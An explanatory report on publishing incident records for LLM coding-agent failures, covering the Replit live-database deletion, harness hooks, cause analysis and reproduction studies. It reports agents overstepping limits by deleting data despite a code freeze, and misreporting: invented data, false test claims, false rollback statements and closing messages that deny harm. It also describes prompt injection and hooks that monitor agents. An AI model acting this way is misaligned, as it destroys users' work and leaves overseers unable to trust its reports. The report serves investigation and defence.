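# Public incident logs for LLM agent failures: what a record should contain and whether publication improves releases

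## How agents fail and what traces a failure leaves

A large language model (LLM) agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a shell, a web browser or an API. Programmers use agents to edit files, run tests and change databases, often with nobody watching each step. When an agent fails, the result can be worse than a wrong answer. Agents delete files, stop before the work is complete, claim to have run tests that they never ran, and access systems that their users meant to keep off limits. A public incident log collects structured descriptions of these failures, which developers write and anyone can read. It could help someone who was not there find the cause of a failure, and help the company that supplies the agent test its next version against the failures of the last one.

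### The Replit deletion of July 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app on Replit, a browser-based platform whose agent writes and runs code from requests in ordinary language. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing without his approval, but it deleted the app's live database. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reported the loss of data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, published by Lemkin's own company, he had typed his warning eleven times in capital letters.

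Before Lemkin discovered that Replit's agent had deleted his production database, he had complained that the agent was covering up bugs with invented data and giving false reports about a unit test (a small automatic check on one piece of code), according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). After the deletion, the agent wrote that the database could not be rolled back to an earlier copy. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and it worked.

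Much of the press coverage repeated the agent's own explanation, that it had "panicked" on seeing empty query results. That explanation deserves little weight, because the model generated it in reply to an accusing question, by the same process that produced the false statement about rollback. A log could at least show whether a query did return nothing just before the destructive command, but outsiders never got that log. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* pointed out that Lemkin posted screenshots but not his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events. A few days later Vanlightly, who writes about software, came upon a second case, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent had deleted the files of a user who was trying it out.

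### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program on the user's machine assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The prompt contains standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, a note on permissions and writable folders, the current working directory and, last, the user's request. The model generates some reasoning, followed by either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. If it is a tool call, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call, and control returns to the user. A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

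Each of the common failures can be located in this loop. A deletion is a tool call that the program carried out. An early stop is a closing message sent before the work is done, which the loop accepts because it ends when the model stops calling tools. Bolin's description includes no step that checks the message against the work, so a false report that "all tests pass" also ends the turn, whether or not a test command appears among the calls.

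What an agent can access depends on its tools. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox that limits access to files and the network. External tools that a user connects do not run in that sandbox, and Bolin notes that they must enforce their own limits.

### Model and harness

The harness is everything in the loop apart from the model. This software supplies the system prompt (the standing instructions), runs the tools and manages the text that the model sees. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses the word in this sense for the software around the Claude models in the company's coding agent.

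The distinction matters because the model and the harness can each cause the same symptom. When an agent breaks an instruction, the model may have received the instruction and generated the forbidden call anyway. The harness may also have removed the instruction before the model acted. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and when a session nears that limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a session may be lost in this step. The two failures look identical to the user, and only the text sent to the model when it made the call shows which one occurred.

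In Lemkin's case, Replit supplied the harness and, according to The Stack, Anthropic supplied the models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Lemkin had not realised that his preview and his live app shared one database. Replit changed its own platform in response. A spokesperson told The Cyber Express' *Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (2025) that the platform would now separate the development and live databases automatically, which developers previously had to do by hand. Replit also gave the agent access to the company's internal documentation, which SaaStr says the agent lacked when it made the false statement about rollback.

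None of this required a new model. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed agent failures, generally attributes such failures to the whole system, in which a model's behaviour combines with credentials, tool access and delegated authority. Lemkin fairly objected that separate databases do not make the agent obey a code freeze, though they limit what it can destroy. He doubted that the planning-only mode Replit promised would make it obey either.

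Here, "release" means any change that a vendor ships to users, because an agent's behaviour can change even when its model does not. A release may contain new model weights (the numbers that training produces), a new harness version, a new system prompt or a new default setting. Codex carries instructions written for particular models inside the program that users install, so an update can change what a model reads without changing its weights. Since version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor have started by default in a mode where a classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones without asking the user. In earlier versions, sessions started that way only for subscribers to certain plans. Two people using the same model can therefore have agents that behave differently. A release that makes behaviour worse is a regression, and Claude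 Code had one in the spring of 2026.

### Hooks

Developers can watch the loop from inside by means of hooks, which are programs that the harness runs at fixed points. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists more than thirty such points for Claude Code. The most useful for catching failures are the start of a session, the moment before a tool call, the moment after one, and the point at which the model finishes responding, which the documentation calls `Stop`. At each of them the harness hands the hook a description of the event in JSON, a plain-text format made of named fields. Abridged, an event that precedes a tool call looks like this:

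```json
{
  "tool_name": "Bash",
  "tool_input": { "command": "rm -rf /tmp/build" }
}
```

In Anthropic's example, the model issues a Bash command to delete a folder and everything inside it. The harness holds the call while the hook, a short script, searches the command for `rm -rf`. The script finds it and returns JSON with the field `permissionDecision` set to `deny`. Claude Code then blocks the call, gives the model the reason, and continues the session. For a less destructive command such as `rm file.txt`, the script would return nothing, and the call would go through the normal permission checks.

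A rule of this kind only matches text. A command can empty a database without containing `rm -rf`, so the example hook might not have blocked a deletion like Replit's.

Whether a hook can block an action or only record it depends partly on when it runs. A hook that runs before a tool call can refuse the call, but if it runs after a call that deleted files, it can only report the deletion. A hook at the end of a turn could check whether a test run mentioned in the agent's closing message took place. The event often includes the location of the session's transcript, according to Agentic Software Engineering's *Hooks*, a guide for developers, so a script could search the transcript for that run.

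Cursor and Codex also offer hooks, but the names and formats differ. For shell commands, the Cursor equivalent of `PreToolUse` in Claude Code is `beforeShellExecution`. A team that uses several agents therefore has to write the same rule several times.

Some organisations use hooks only to record what agents do. Elastic, which sells search and security software, installed a script on its developers' machines that approves and logs every action by Cursor's agent. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* reports that the script logged over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines within about two months. The company chose not to block actions because it feared that blocking would slow developers down and lead them to remove the tool.

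Its account also describes how hooks fail. By default, Cursor lets an action proceed if the hook crashes before returning a response. A script whose folder path contained a space never ran, and no error appeared. Newly installed hooks did not run until the user restarted Cursor. An empty hook log may therefore mean either that nothing went wrong or that the hooks did not work.

### Session log, hook log and incident record

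An agent failure can leave three kinds of written trace, and different people can read each.

| Trace | What it holds | Who produces it | Who can read it |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Session log | Prompts, model outputs, tool calls and tool results from one run | The harness | The user, and the vendor so far as it keeps the data it receives |
| Hook log | The events that a hook's rule caught | A script that the user or an employer installs | Whoever controls the script's output |
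| Incident record | A structured description of one failure | A person | Anyone, once that person publishes it |

The session log is the fullest of these traces. Claude Code writes it as a plain-text file on the user's own machine. The vendor receives much of the same material because the model runs on its servers. Codex, for example, resends the conversation with every request, though OpenAI lets customers choose an arrangement under which it retains none of their data. Users can't read all of the model's reasoning in their own copy, because Codex receives it as a readable summary and an encrypted block that only OpenAI's servers can open. A session log also may not show what a command destroyed. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it but can't do this for a remote database, so the log may contain the command that deleted the data but no trace of the data itself.

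A hook log holds less, sometimes by design. Elastic's script leaves out prompts, model responses and file contents, which made it easier for the company to assure its engineers that nobody was reading their conversations. As a result, an investigator can see what the agent did but not what anyone had asked it to do. When a hook's rule fires and reveals a failure, that hook is called the detecting hook, and it is often the reason anyone knows about the failure.

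Developers can seldom publish the session log itself, and Elastic's data suggest why. Agents on its machines constantly read `.env` files, which hold programs' connection settings and often their passwords. A session log stores the results of tool calls, so it is likely to contain such secrets, along with private code. The public therefore has to rely on incident records, in which a person has chosen what to include, and someone who writes one without the log can get basic facts wrong. For example, the summary in the OECD incident monitor's entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), which is labelled "AI generated", describes "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got his data back.

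### Incidents and near misses

An incident is an event in which an agent's action harmed a real party. A near miss is an agent failure that could have caused harm but was stopped in time or happened to cause none. The Replit deletion counts as a modest incident. Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, though he also said that the app was only a demo. If Replit had separated the two databases a week earlier, the same command would have wiped only some test data, making it a near miss. A near miss can therefore be as useful as an incident for finding the cause of a failure.

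Near misses rarely become public. Kumar and colleagues hold 92 records of failures that involved no attacker, and in 87 of them somebody was harmed. They count harm as realised only when a real party suffered a real consequence, and the OECD similarly separates incidents from hazards. The share of all agent failures that cause harm is probably lower than these records suggest, because people are more likely to report the failures that hurt them.

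The rest of this report covers what an incident record should contain so that an outsider can find the cause of a failure, given that the session log will usually stay private. It also covers whether publishing such records changes what vendors ship.

The Replit case suggests that publication can speed up improvements, but it proves little. Jason Lemkin posted about the deletion on 18 July. Two days later Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, opened his reply with "We saw Jason's post", as NDTV quotes him, and announced that Replit had begun rolling out the separation of databases over the weekend. Publicity surely had something to do with the speed. But on 19 July Lemkin had already cited Replit's promise that improvements were "coming soon", so his posts may only have hastened work that the company had planned.

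## What an investigator needs in order to find the cause

The cause of an agent's failure is often unclear even when the damage is obvious. To help investigators find it, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what can go wrong in and around an agent and matches the possible causes with the evidence needed to test them.

They take their definitions from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Experts deliberated over these definitions for more than 18 months, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights,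 or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is something that could plausibly lead to an incident. This is broad enough to include both a near miss and a live database password that an agent could read but never has.

Aviation accident investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts causes into four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that preceded them, unsafe supervision, and the influence of the organisation. Investigators start from the pilot's mistake and work back to whatever made it likely. Ezell and colleagues borrow this approach to investigate an agent's mistakes.

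### Three groups of causes

System factors come from how a developer built the agent, and they stay the same from one use to the next. They include training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt, and scaffolding, which is the code that assembles prompts and passes tool calls back and forth. Scaffolding and the system prompt make up most of the harness. One bad system factor can affect every user at once. In April 2025 OpenAI shipped an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter people. The company suspected that several training changes had together caused the problem, though each had looked beneficial on its own. A month later xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which xAI attributed to a change in the system prompt.

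Contextual factors are specific to the particular job. The task may be vague, conflict with another instruction, or come with too little time or computing budget. A tool may be unavailable, run outdated libraries, hide its error messages from the agent, or give the agent more access than the job needs. The information the agent relies on may be behind a paywall or false. It may also contain a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants hoping the agent will obey it.

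Cognitive errors are the faults closest to the harm. Ezell and colleagues sort them under observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution, following a method for analysing human error in nuclear power plants. In their example, an agent adds card payments to a web application through Stripe, a payment service. It might overlook a route that the code already contains and plan a duplicate, which is a failure of observation. If it doesn't grasp that subscriptions bill customers repeatedly, that is a failure of understanding. Building its own card form when Stripe supplies a safer one would be a bad decision, and leaving out the error handling would be a failure of execution. They stress that these labels describe visible faults in behaviour and don't imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

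In this scheme, system and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which lead to harm. If an agent sends private data to a stranger after reading a malicious web page, the page is a contextual factor, and the weak filter that let its text through is a system factor. Naming both helps because the vendor can improve the filter and the user can block the site.

An investigator needs activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. Some of this would go into the incident report, with private material removed. Developers would keep the rest, including complete logs and a record of changes to each version, and give it to investigators on request. For a severe incident, they might also let investigators rerun the same version of the model.

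Ezell and colleagues tried the framework on EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant give away confidential data. Using public information, they could suggest a factor in each group, but they couldn't tell whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Those two faults may well need different fixes.

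### Where the framework is weak

The framework is a proposal, and the paper does not test whether two investigators would find the same cause for the same incident. They could easily disagree when choosing among the 46 causes in its appendix. For example, a misread request could go under "understanding", as a misinterpretation of information, or under "decision-making", as a misinterpretation of what the user intended.

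The nearest figures on agreement come from a simpler scheme. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) used language models to sort public agent incidents by root cause. A model relabeled 72 of the incidents without access to the earlier labels and assigned the same cause to 55. Agreement on a list of 46 causes would probably be lower.

The framework also lacks clear counterparts to two of the four levels in the aviation system it borrowed from, those concerning supervision and the organisation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends that insurers demand incident reports covering all three of the framework's groups and the chain of organisational decisions behind the technical failure. One such decision contributed to the Replit deletion, where the platform had left it to customers to separate their test data from their live data.

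Investigating an attack requires further evidence. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to set out what a report should contain when someone has compromised an agent. It extends Ezell and colleagues' list with every read and write to the agent's memory, the person or agent that delegated each task, the trust boundaries between components, and the messages between agents. Memory matters because an attacker can plant something there long before it does harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that existing memory systems may not support tracing these reads and writes. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that a compromised agent may alter its own logs. They doubt that every incident has a faulty component, since a failure can arise from how components interact even when each works as expected.

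### A deleted directory and three explanations

Suppose a project has two folders named `output`. The one at the top level holds last week's results, and the one inside `staging` holds temporary files. A user asks an agent to delete the temporary files but keep the `output` folder, meaning the one with the results, and later the results are gone.

The instruction may have dropped out of the context when the session grew long and the harness replaced it with a summary that mentioned the clean-up but not the exception. Ezell and colleagues would probably class this as a scaffolding failure. Wang and colleagues describe a real case in which a user told an assistant built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest deletions but not make them. The assistant lost that instruction when it compacted its context, and it deleted more than 200 emails.

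Or the tool may have resolved the wrong path. If the model generated `rm -rf output`, which was the right command inside `staging`, but the tool ran it from the top level, that would be a contextual factor.

Another possible cause is a cognitive error, in which the model misread "the `output` folder" in the request as the one in `staging`, kept that folder, and deleted the results by their full path.

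| Rival explanations | Evidence that separates them | How to read it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Dropped instruction or misread request | The text that the harness sent to the model just before the deletion | If the instruction is missing, the harness dropped it. If it is there, the model had it and acted against it. |
| Dropped instruction or wrong path | The full path that the tool acted on, beside the command | If the tool deleted a different folder from the one the command was written for, the path was wrong. |
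| Wrong path or misread request | The command, beside the last working directory that the model had received | A bare `output` after a result that placed the agent in `staging` points to the path. The full path to the results points to a misreading. |

An investigator can settle some of this without reading the prompt. If the harness never summarised the session between the instruction and the deletion, a dropped instruction is very unlikely. The state of the disk also helps, because an agent that had lost the exception would probably have deleted both folders, whereas under the other two explanations `staging/output` would still be there.

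The explanations can also overlap. If the tool ran the command in the wrong folder, the results would have been lost even if the model could see the instruction, so a missing instruction doesn't prove that its absence caused the loss. If the instruction was present and the path was correct, the model may have misunderstood the request, or it may have understood and deleted the folder anyway. Only its reasoning text seems to provide direct evidence of which happened.

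### What reasoning text is worth

Many models work through a task in text before they act. Ezell and colleagues list this text as one of the few kinds of evidence relevant to all three groups of causes. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent wrote in this text that it planned to cheat by skipping unit tests, and investigators could read the plan.

The same authors caution that stated reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced the action. They also cite an experiment in which developers penalised models for reasoning about cheating. Such penalties can teach a model to hide its cheating. Vendors may also withhold the reasoning text or supply only a summary.

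An investigator might learn little even from an agent's complete reasoning text. Wang and colleagues examined 164 sessions in which agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash had caused harm in a simulated environment. In 64 of them, the agent had already read a tool output that revealed the danger, such as a list of files with no contents. Yet according to the model that judged the transcripts, the agent did not name the danger in its own text before the harmful step in any of the 164 sessions. The agents' closing messages were even worse evidence, because Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49.

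An outside developer can establish a good deal without any of this text if something recorded the commands, the folders they ran in and the state of the disk before and after. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes one such system, in which one program sits between the agent and its tools, another catches each shell command and a third watches the file system. After the session, the system compares their records with the agent's own account. With such records, a developer could tell whether the path was wrong. To tell whether the instruction had dropped out, they would also need the text sent to the model, or at least the summary that replaced the conversation.

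Investigators need to collect evidence quickly, because it can be deleted. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, found that the session transcript was the richest source of evidence because it records reasoning, tool calls and the state of the context. OpenClaw also keeps separate runtime logs, but it deletes them after 24 hours.

Investigators of the same incident can also have access to different evidence, as *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes. A company that deploys an agent can gather prompts and tool calls but not the model itself, while a regulator starts with only the reported outputs and whatever the company hands over. Even a full session log is not always enough. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) reports that such logs often miss the function calls inside the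 surrounding application, so a log might not show that the application's own code rewrote a path.

### Can a model find the failing step in a log?

Logs are long and slow to read, so researchers have tried giving the log of a failed session to a language model and asking where the session went wrong.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the usual definition of a failure's cause in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* An action is a decisive error if the failed run would have succeeded with a correct action in its place and everything after it proceeding correctly. The earliest decisive error counts as the cause. They labelled 184 failures from multi-agent systems. Three experts spent a total of about 84 hours on the labels and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own. The best automated method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

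Newer models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on the same benchmark. On short logs, which average nine steps, GPT-5.6 Terra found the failing step 52% of the time and Claude Opus 5 found it 51% of the time. On logs averaging 29 steps, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest at 39%, and Opus 5 scored 36%. The long-log scores are multiples of 1/28, which suggests that those two models differ by a single log. Real coding sessions can involve hundreds of tool calls, so accuracy there may be lower still.

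Some of the error may lie in the benchmark. *DoVer* (2025) questioned how certain its labels are, and used a better prompt to raise GPT-4o's accuracy at identifying the failing step from 6% to 24%. Zheng and colleagues also found that small open models contain more information about the failing step than their answers show. A simple classifier trained on the internal activations of one seven-billion-parameter model found the step in 48% of short logs, compared with 14% for the best prompt. This method requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for Claude or GPT.

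These scores are only a loose guide to how well a judge would diagnose a deleted directory. The benchmark's logs come from agents that failed to answer research questions, where the first mistake may be subtle. In a deletion, the harmful command is usually easy to find, and the difficulty is explaining it. A judge could correctly pick out `rm -rf output` and still not know which of the three explanations is true. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes AgentRx, a method that has a model write rules a correct run should obey, then checks each step against them. A rule against deleting the results would flag the deletion whichever explanation was true. The definition of a decisive error also covers only actions by agents, so it would exclude the earliest fault in the session if the harness dropped the instruction from its summary.

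### Rerunning the failure

An investigator can test a suspected cause by changing it and running the agent again. Wang and colleagues did this for public incidents without any vendor's logs. They treat a report as a claim that some hazard caused the harm, and they build two offline copies of the situation that differ only in that hazard. The effect of the hazard is then

effect = P(harm with the hazard) − P(harm without it)

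where each probability is the share of sessions that end in harm. A program decides whether harm occurred by checking the final files and records, and ignores what the agent claims.

For the Replit deletion, the hazard was a test suite that used the live database. In the control sessions, the tests used a temporary database instead. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions where the tests used the live database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

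Across 108 such rebuilds of 96 incidents, five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it. The headline reproduction rate is 89% of the rebuilds, but the five models initially reproduced the harm in only 57 of the 108. The other reproductions came later, from older or weaker models and from rebuilds that the researchers had revised.

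A more precise version of the test suits the case of the lost `output` folder. The researchers took 208 harmful sessions, cut each one just before the harmful step, and had the same model choose that step again five times. They then repeated this with one edit, such as restating the user's rule or adding a warning about the hazard. They counted an edit as pointing to a cause if it at least halved the harm and a neutral note of the same length did not. Restating the rule met this standard in 32 sessions. A developer who suspects a dropped instruction could likewise put the missing line back and check whether the model still deletes the folder.

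At least one edit worked in 118 of the 208 sessions. More than one worked in 62 of those, so a record with a single "root cause" field fits those sessions poorly. In another 42 sessions, the model took the harmful step again in at least four of the five repeats, and no edit halved the harm, not even a warning placed directly before the step.

A successful rebuild shows that a cause can produce the harm, not that it did so in the original incident. The result can also depend on the harness. When the researchers ran the Replit rebuild three times each in Codex and Claude Code, both agents asked for permission and deleted nothing. Rebuilding is also partly guesswork. When a second model rebuilt 11 of the incidents from the same records, the result matched the first rebuild's on whether the incident repeated in only 6 cases.

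Much of the guesswork comes from what reports leave out. Of the 51 rebuilds in which the five models caused no harm at first, 11 lacked a product detail that the report had not mentioned. Twelve never reproduced the failure, and seven of those were destructive actions or failures in cloud operations. Their reports gave the harmful command but little of the conversation and tool output that led up to it, which an investigator would need to tell whether the model dropped an instruction or misread it.

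## An incident record, field by field

Investigators who reconstruct a failure from a public report have to guess at any details the writer left out. Fixed fields can prompt the writer for those details while the session log still exists. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, describe what a mandatory reporting regime should require, and they want voluntary reports to draw on the same content. Their proposal covers AI incidents in general, so records of agent failures also need fields for tool calls, settings and hooks.

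### A worked record

The record below is invented. It covers the case of the two `output` folders, in which a user asked an agent to delete temporary files and lost last week's results.

```json
{
  "notice": "INVENTED EXAMPLE. No such product or event exists.",
  "record_id": "EX-2026-0117",
  "schema_version": "1.0",
  "kind": "incident",
  "reporter": "user of the agent, no tie to the vendor",
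  "times": {
    "first_action": "2026-09-14T14:02:11+02:00",
    "detected": "2026-09-14T14:02:13+02:00",
    "contained": "2026-09-14T14:09:40+02:00",
    "published": "2026-09-21T10:00:00+02:00"
  },
  "system": {
    "model_requested": "example-model-4",
    "model_that_answered": "example-model-4-20260820",
    "harness": "ExampleCode 3.8.2",
    "settings": { "reasoning_effort": "medium", "approval": "automatic" },
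    "session_state": "41 minutes old, never idle, never summarised",
    "system_prompt": "vendor default for 3.8.2"
  },
  "task": "Delete temporary files from a data project",
  "permissions": "read, write and delete in /project; no network",
  "detecting_hook": {
    "name": "protected-folders",
    "version": "1.3",
    "installed": "2026-08-03T09:00:00+02:00",
    "runs": "after every shell command",
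    "rule": "Alert if a folder on the protected list is missing",
    "mode": "alerts the user, sends nothing to the model",
    "hits": 3,
    "hits_checked": 3,
    "hits_genuine": 1
  },
  "context": {
    "instruction": "Delete the temporary files but keep the output folder with last week's results.",
    "instruction_in_last_prompt": true,
    "preceding_steps": [
      "Agent runs: cd staging. Tool returns: /project/staging",
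      "Shell times out. Harness restarts it in /project without telling the model"
    ],
    "tool_call": "rm -rf output",
    "folder_last_shown_to_model": "/project/staging",
    "folder_used_by_tool": "/project",
    "tool_result": "exit code 0, no text"
  },
  "outcome": {
    "checked_on_disk": "/project/output is gone (7 files). /project/staging/output is intact.",
    "agent_claim": "Removed the temporary files and kept the results."
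  },
  "severity": {
    "harm_done": 2,
    "harm_possible": 2,
    "reversibility": "partial: backup held 5 files, staff redid 2 in two days",
    "confidence": "high: reporter compared the disk with the backup"
  },
  "reproduction": {
    "setup": "dummy project with the same folders and a forced time-out",
    "attempts": [
      { "harness": "3.8.2", "runs": 10, "results_deleted": 6 },
      { "harness": "3.8.1", "runs": 10, "results_deleted": 0 }
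    ]
  },
  "denominator": {
    "unit": "sessions with a delete command while the hook was running",
    "since": "2026-08-03",
    "all_versions": 412,
    "version_3.8.2": 38,
    "failures": 1
  },
  "evidence": [
    "Reproduction project, public",
    "Session log, held by reporter, sha256:9f2c...41e1",
    "Vendor ticket EX-5521"
  ],
  "redactions": [
    "Project path shortened to /project",
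    "Contents of the result files left out"
  ],
  "corrections": [
    {
      "date": "2026-09-24",
      "field": "system.harness",
      "was": "3.8.1",
      "now": "3.8.2",
      "reason": "Session log shows an update that morning"
    }
  ]
}
```

An outsider can find the cause from this record without seeing the session log. The last prompt still contained the instruction, so the harness hadn't dropped it. The command was correct for the last folder path the model had received, but the shell had restarted and the tool ran the command in a different folder, so the fault lies in the harness.

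### Times, versions and settings

The identifier lets a vendor cite the failure in its release notes and shows when two registries have recorded the same event. The `kind` field separates incidents from near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) likewise classifies how far a risk has materialised separately from the type of incident. The `reporter` field matters because vendors, customers and competitors have different reasons to publish.

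A record needs four times: when the agent took its first harmful action, when the problem was detected, when it was contained, and when the incident was made public. The gap between the first two shows how quickly a person or system noticed the problem. The gap between detection and containment, about seven and a half minutes here, is how long the agent could have continued doing damage after detection. The publication date is needed to assess whether publicity had any effect, since a fix that shipped before publication can't be a response to it.

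Every timestamp needs a time zone because vendors release new versions often. Anthropic's *Changelog* lists version 2.1.113 of Claude Code on 17 April 2026 and version 2.1.114 on the next day. When it was 11.30 pm on 17 April in San Francisco, it was 18 April in London. The exact version number identifies the program the user had installed, but vendors can also change things on their servers without changing that number, and an investigator may then have only the timestamp to work from.

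The model's name alone can suggest the wrong cause of a failure. In April 2026 Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes in the company's products, including Claude Code, and found its API unaffected. One of those changes, which Willison (2026) singled out, cleared the model's older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and a bug then repeated the clearing on every turn. To diagnose a failure in such a session, an investigator would need to know the harness version and that the session had been idle, so the example has a `session_state` field.

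The record should also include settings such as reasoning effort and the rules for approving commands, for the same reason. The system prompt is harder to record because many users can't read it, but if it ships inside the harness, the harness version identifies it. Users who have added their own instructions should include them, or at least mention that they exist.

### The task and the tool call

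A reader needs to know the task to judge whether the action was a failure, because deleting a folder may be what the user asked for. The permissions show what else the agent could have accessed.

The context fields hold the evidence that distinguishes one cause from another. For each important step, the writer should record both what the model received and what the tool did, because a harness can make the two differ. According to another changelog entry, Anthropic changed Claude Code's notifications about background commands so that the model sees only the start and end of any command over 1,000 characters. A user's copy of such a command might contain a dangerous middle section that the notification left out.

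The outcome field should record the observed state of the disk, the database or whatever else the agent changed. The agent's own account goes in a separate field, because a false report is a failure that a vendor may want to fix on its own.

Reporters also make mistakes, so the `corrections` field keeps the old value next to the new one. Without it, someone who had tested version 3.8.1 because the record first listed that version would never learn why the failure didn't appear.

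### A poor record of the same event

Here is the same invented deletion as an annoyed user might report it:

```json
{
  "notice": "INVENTED EXAMPLE of a poor record",
  "title": "ExampleCode wiped a week of work",
  "date": "14 September",
  "description": "I told it to keep the output folder and it deleted it anyway. When I complained, it admitted that it had ignored my instruction.",
  "severity": "9/10"
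}
```

Everything in the record may be true as far as the user knows, but it would still mislead a vendor. The vendor would probably train the model to follow instructions better, which would leave the bug in the shell unfixed. The model had followed its instructions, and its "admission" was a reply to an accusation.

| Question | Full record | Poor record |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Did the model still have the instruction? | Yes, in the last prompt | Unknown |
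| Which folder did the command apply to? | `/project`, though the model had last received `/project/staging` | Unknown |
| Which release caused it? | Probably 3.8.2, since 3.8.1 passed ten runs | Unknown |
| Did the user get the files back? | Five of seven from backup | Unknown |
| How often does this happen? | Once in 38 sessions with a deletion on 3.8.2 | Unknown |
| Can the vendor test a fix? | Yes, with the dummy project | Only by guessing at the setup |

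### Why the hook's installation date matters

In the full record, the hook has been running since 3 August. The zeros for July are missing data, so a reader can't use them to conclude anything about that month.

The date a detector was installed can change how one reads a complaint. In the spring of 2026 Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, reported that Claude Code had become worse. Her evidence included counts from a hook that fired when the agent gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that the hook's hits rose from zero in early March to around ten a day. Knowledge Space's *Agent Scope Evasion*, a guide for developers, gives a total of 173 hits in 17 days but no installation date. The earlier zero is evidence that the agent changed if the hook had already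 been running for weeks, but not if Laurenzo installed it on the day of the first hit.

The rule's version also matters, because adding ten phrases to a list can double the number of hits even when the agent's behavior hasn't changed. Hooks can fail silently, as Elastic found, so it's safer to count the sessions in which the hook ran than to assume it ran in every session after installation.

Hooks can also alter the behaviour they measure. In the bug report *[BUG] False "Hook Error" labels cause Claude to prematurely end turns*, a user claims that Claude Code labelled working hooks as errors and passed the labels to the model, which then stopped early. A hook that counts early stops could therefore have caused some of its own hits. A hook that blocks certain phrases could reduce its hits without improving the model's behaviour. According to Knowledge Space, a model that can't write "pre-existing"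 will write that the bug "falls into a separate refactor" and still not fix it. The `mode` field therefore states whether the hook blocks anything and whether its output reaches the model.

### False positives and precision

Laurenzo's hook matched phrases, and Knowledge Space sorts the matches into five categories. The two largest are "ownership dodging", with 73 matches on phrases such as "existing issue", and "permission-seeking", with 40 on phrases such as "should I continue?" The five categories add up to 149, which leaves 24 of the 173 matches unexplained. Publishing the count for each phrase would make such a gap easier to resolve.

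A rule that only matches text will count a phrase as a failure even when it is harmless or welcome. "Existing issue" is accurate if the test was failing before the agent touched the code. "Known limitation" might appear in documentation that the user asked for. An agent that asks "should I continue?" before deleting a live database is doing what Lemkin wanted from Replit's agent.

The share of hits that are genuine failures is the hook's precision, and the way to estimate it is to read a random sample. Suppose a hook flags 400 sessions out of 2,400. A reviewer picks 100 of the 400 at random, reads the log around each hit, and judges 72 to be genuine. Then

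precision ≈ 72 / 100 = 72%

The 95% confidence interval is about 63% to 80%, so the 400 hits probably include about 288 genuine failures, and plausibly between 250 and 320.

The reviewer should write down what counts as genuine before starting and shouldn't know which release each session came from. Otherwise, a reviewer who already believes the new release is worse may judge its sessions more harshly. A second reader can check part of the sample to see how often the two disagree.

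Each release needs its own sample because the hook's precision can change between releases. Suppose the hook fires 100 times under the old release with a precision of 90%, and 200 times under the new one with a precision of 45%. The hits have doubled, but both releases have 90 genuine failures. The new model may just use the phrase more often when nothing has failed.

Precision doesn't include the failures that the hook missed. The reviewer can estimate those by reading a sample of the 2,000 sessions without a hit. If 4 out of 100 contain a failure, the hook missed about 80 in total, but the sample is small, so the true number could be from about 30 to 200.

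The hook in the worked record uses a simpler rule that checks whether a folder exists, so the agent's wording can't trigger it. Two of the three times it fired were still false positives, because users had moved protected folders themselves.

### Reproduction attempts and the denominator

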